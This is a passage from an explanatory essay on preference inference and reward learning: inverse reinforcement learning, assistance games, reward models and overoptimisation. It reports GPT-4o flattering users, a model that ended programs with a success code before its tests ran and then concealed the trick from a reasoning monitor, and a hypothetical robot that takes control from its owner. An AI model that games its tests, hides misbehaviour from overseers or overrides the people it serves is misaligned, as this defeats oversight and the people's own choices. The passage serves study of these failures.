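The model also treats mistakes as random. If she prefers cake but always takes whatever is at the front of the fridge, and the apples are at the front, then after ten afternoons the observer is 99.995 per cent sure that she prefers apples. Later researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short planning horizons and inconsistent attitudes to delay, but each model works only for the biases its designers included.

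Another possibility is a person who likes cake but chooses perversely, so that the better an option is, the less likely she is to take it (β = −1). She takes the apple with probability 0.73, the same as the person who likes apples and chooses sensibly. Because both explanations predict her choices equally well, the odds between them stay the same however many afternoons the observer watches.

### Does simplicity rule out the perverse chooser?

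*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a prior favouring short programs does not capture most people's judgement that the perverse chooser is far-fetched. The paper assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. The observer must split this policy into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible if *p*(*R*) is the person's actual policy.

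Without further assumptions, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner can ignore its input. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such uninformative pairs from the policy itself:

- a planner that produces her policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else;
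- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

All three uninformative pairs are nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward yields her policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and those instructions take 50, each uninformative pair needs at most 1,000,050 bits.

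Negation causes more trouble. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that first reverses the sign of its reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

so the true pair and its negative produce identical behaviour and differ in length by only a few bits. One describes a person who pursues what she wants with the usual human lapses, and the other a person who wants the reverse and fails at it in an elaborate way.

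These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's title. A prior that halves a pair's weight for each extra bit would still favour the intended pair if it were the shortest, even by a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the shortest, because it has to record the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. But a pair that contains more information than the policy might still be the shortest way to generate that policy, if a brain really does work by planning for something like a reward.

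A physical theory with one law that listed every event in history would fit all the evidence, but physicists don't abandon simplicity for that reason. They too lack a complete theory and still expect the true one to be short, which counts against the conjecture. The comparison with physics helps less with the negative pair. An observer who wants only to predict the next snack can use any compatible pair, but a robot that acts on the reward half will buy apples under one pair and throw them away under the other. Simplicity favours one of these pairs by only a few bits, and another programming language might reverse the order, so it is a poor basis for deciding what the robot should do.

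One could also ask her, but her saying that she likes apples is strong evidence against the perverse explanation only if the observer assumes that she usually tells the truth about what she wants. Her policy already includes everything she would say, so the negated planner reproduces her words along with her choices.

Penalising computing time as well as program length does not help either. The planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy does, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to make the other two uninformative pairs nearly as fast.

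Looking inside the chooser is more promising than observing behaviour alone. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her action is the same in both cases, but her program would estimate her chances from the cards in the first and from Bob's manner in the second. Reading the program would show which case is true, provided that the reader knows which variable stands for her chance of winning. In a brain, finding that variable is a version of the problem of finding the toys in the robot's model.

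People often agree about what others want and when others have made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption, that people usually choose what they like, rules out the perverse chooser, who consistently chooses what they dislike. The designer must supply this assumption because it does not come from observation.

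### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Even if the designer has assumed the right planner, the data may fit many rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones remain when the observer has unlimited data. Two kinds of change to a reward matter most. *Shaping* adds the discounted change in a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a bonus for each toy in a box that is taken back if the toy is removed. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

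| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Everything an optimal person might do in each state | Everything except which actions are best |
| How often a noisy chooser of known reliability takes each action | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping that is equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
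| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order of the one-step rewards |
| Choices between gambles on complete histories | The scale, as well as whatever noisy comparisons of complete histories leave open |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference in utility. With β at 1, a person who chooses the apple 73 per cent of the time has a utility gap of 1, and one who chooses it 95 per cent of the time has a gap of 3. Someone who never made mistakes would choose the apple every time with either gap. But this method works only if people err exactly as the formula predicts, and real people don't. Skalse and colleagues point out that it relies heavily on that assumption.

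Much of the ambiguity is harmless. A robot that only needs the best policy in the environment where it learned can use most of these sources, because the same actions are best under all the remaining reward functions. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they can show that someone ranks apples above cheese and cheese above cake without showing whether she would swap cheese for an even chance of apples or cake, so the robot can't choose between actions with uncertain results.

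Rewards inferred in one environment can give the wrong values in another. Suppose a vending machine gives an apple or a cake with equal probability, and the observer learns only that pressing its button is worth 0.5 on average. Rewards of 1 for the apple and 0 for the cake fit this, and so do −9 and 10. If a new machine gives apples 90 per cent of the time, pressing its button is worth 0.9 under the first pair of rewards and −7.1 under the second. Other pairs that fit the old machine could give any value for the new one.

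Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If a source cannot rule out redistribution, the learned reward can assign any average to any action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. This ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on the action's result. Data from several environments can also reduce it. Watching people use both vending machines solves the vending-machine problem, but it doesn't help identify the perverse chooser, who chooses perversely at every machine.

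### When the person knows that the robot is learning

The models so far assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object to this assumption and to the idea that a robot should adopt the reward it infers as its own. For example, a robot that watches its owner in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee for itself.

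Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning replaces observation with a two-player game, which later writers often call an *assistance game*. At the start, a hidden parameter θ, which determines the reward function, is drawn from a prior distribution. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only the prior. At each step both players see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ is the robot's. A value learner treats the person's behaviour as evidence about its own utility function. In the assistance game, she can also choose actions that teach the robot about θ, and the shared reward gives her a reason to do so.

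The paper's example shows how teaching differs from acting well on one's own. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

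Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour then concludes that θ is below 0.5, averages over that range to get 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92, where 92(1 − θ) = 51, and, by symmetry, 51/92.

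The robot can adapt in turn by treating one of each as a sign that θ lies in that range. An algorithm that assumed she was just being efficient would infer that θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people guiding a robot around a grid. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An instructive one also visited other good places. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with three or ten features, the robot estimated the reward better and lost less of it after instructive demonstrations. It did best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, because too many reward functions predicted the same path if it assumed the person was perfect.

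One can find the best pair of policies by treating the game as a planning problem for a single coordinator who doesn't know θ. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This problem is far easier than a general game with private information, but still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational, as long as the designer supplies a model of how they act.

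The calculation assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance. A real owner hasn't read the robot's program, and if the robot misinterprets her demonstration, both can do worse than if she had ignored the robot. The game also assumes that she knows θ, but an owner who has never compared paperclips with staples can't teach the robot which she prefers. The designer must still choose the range of possible θs and the prior over them.

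A robot that serves someone's reward may also have a reason to overrule her. Suppose her own choices would earn her 6 by her true reward, while perfect choices would earn 10. A robot guided only by that reward would have reason to alter her, if it could, so that she always chose perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, because the reward leaves out her interest in deciding for herself unless somebody adds it.

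### Inferring goals with an algorithmic prior

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to infer whether it does. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a goal together with a planner that pursues it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's examples show the difference. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain the curve of its path. A network that plays Go is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its huge number of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a device or as an agent.

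Orseau and colleagues average the predictions of all the devices, do the same for all the agents, and give the two averages equal prior weight. Their agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and all values of ε between 0 and 1 are equally likely in advance. If there are *A* actions, exactly one of which is best each time, then an agent that takes the best one in *k* out of *T* choices has the likelihood

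$$\frac{1}{(A-1)^{T-k}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}.$$

Suppose a machine faces four dishes, one of which holds apples, and takes an apple three times. If the machine is an agent, its goal could be any of the four dishes. The likelihood of the three choices is 1/4 if the goal is apples and 1/108 for each of the other goals, an average of about 0.069. If the dishes stay in the same places, the likelihood for a device with a habit of reaching for one place is 0.05, and the machine is an agent with probability 0.58. If somebody rearranges the dishes every time, the device needs a separate habit for each arrangement. Its likelihood then falls to 1/64, and the probability that the machine is an agent rises to 0.82.

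In both cases, if the machine is an agent, its goal is apples with probability 0.9. With only two dishes, the formula gives 1/4 for either goal, so the machine's three choices of apples are no evidence about its goal. This is because ε can be close to 1, so the model includes an agent that nearly always avoids its own goal, and with two options that agent is the perverse chooser again. With four dishes, an agent that merely avoided cake would have no reason to pick apples every time.

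In the most general version, devices and goals both get prior weights that halve with each extra bit of description. Orseau and colleagues describe the agent side as "inverting" AIXI, since it infers a reward function from actions. But a universal set of devices includes a program that plans for any goal, so any agent can be described as a device by adding at most the length of that program to the description. A prior that penalises slow programs restores the distinction, but it doesn't penalise the agents for the computation they use in planning, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest dividing a goal's weight by four, rather than two, for each extra bit.

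Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, uses a different measure in her 2022 proposal PreDCA. It makes a utility function *U* more probable if it is simple and if a randomly chosen policy would seldom do as well by it as the observed one:

$$P(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,V_U(\pi')\ge V_U(\pi)\,\big]},$$

where π is the observed policy and π′ is drawn from a prior over policies.

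Invented numbers can illustrate how the earlier explanations score. Suppose "more apples" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2³⁰ gets as many apples as the person does. This explanation scores 30 − 10 = 20 bits. If her policy takes 40 bits to describe, a utility function that rewards her exact actions also takes about 40. A random policy matches those actions with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, so the score is about 40 − 40 = 0. Indifference to everything has a very short description, but every policy does equally well by it, so it scores slightly below 0. "Fewer apples" takes perhaps 11 bits, and nearly every policy does better by it than hers, so it scores about −11.

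Kosoy's measure therefore rules out the negative reward, which simplicity alone could not do, by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. This normative assumption is plausible, but it goes wrong where people fail systematically. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes she didn't would count as successfully pursuing a goal of smoking.

Under PreDCA, an AI would apply the measure to agents that could have prevented it from running, then pick out the humans among them and assist them. Kosoy thus tries to derive both whom the AI should serve and what they want. The quantities are uncomputable in general, so the proposal outlines a possible answer but can't yet be run.

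### How current systems get their rewards

Developers of language models use a much simpler form of preference inference. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same prompt. A neural network called a *reward model* gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the chance of preferring the first answer is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

which is the formula for the noisy choice between apple and cake. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Because raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the data don't show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good recipe.

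The scores also reflect whatever the raters reward by mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

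Developers don't need raters for tasks with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics by comparing its final answers with known ones, and on programming by running its code against tests. They avoided neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because they expected the language model to exploit them. They had no such check for general helpfulness, so they used reward models there.

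An automatic check is like the referee in Hutter's chess example, except that tests cover only part of what the developer wants from a program. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in training that learned to end a program with a success code before all the tests had run. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned such tricks, the model could learn to keep using them without mentioning them.

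### What happens when a system optimises a learned reward?

A learned reward is most accurate for behaviour like that in its training data, but a system that optimises it searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody rated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one.

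In the simplest method, the language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. Let *d* be the square root of a standard measure of how far this moves the model from its original behaviour. The large model's score, relative to its starting point, closely followed

$$d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and β is unrelated to the reliability of a noisy chooser. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. By *d* = 4 the whole gain has disappeared, although the small model's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning produced a curve with a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

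Guo, Yang and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training stage, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when they were used for longer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, penalising a language model for moving far from its earlier version may not prevent it from earning high reward without giving better answers. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly scores 1,000. A model that gives this answer one per cent of the time raises its average score by about 10. Its distance from the earlier version is then only about 0.08 on the usual measure, where zero means no change, and 99 per cent of its answers are no better than before. With rarer and larger errors, the score can rise further while the distance shrinks. The penalty does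 work if large errors are rare enough and independent of true quality, and the reward models examined in the paper seemed to be of this kind.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sufficiently small average error on the training distribution guarantees that the optimised policy is nearly as good as the best one, but the error may have to be extremely small. For any fixed level of error, some training distributions allow a very bad policy. For example, a reward model might be right about 9,999 answers in 10,000 but wrongly give its highest score to the remaining one. It would look excellent in tests, but a system that optimised it perfectly would give that one answer every time.
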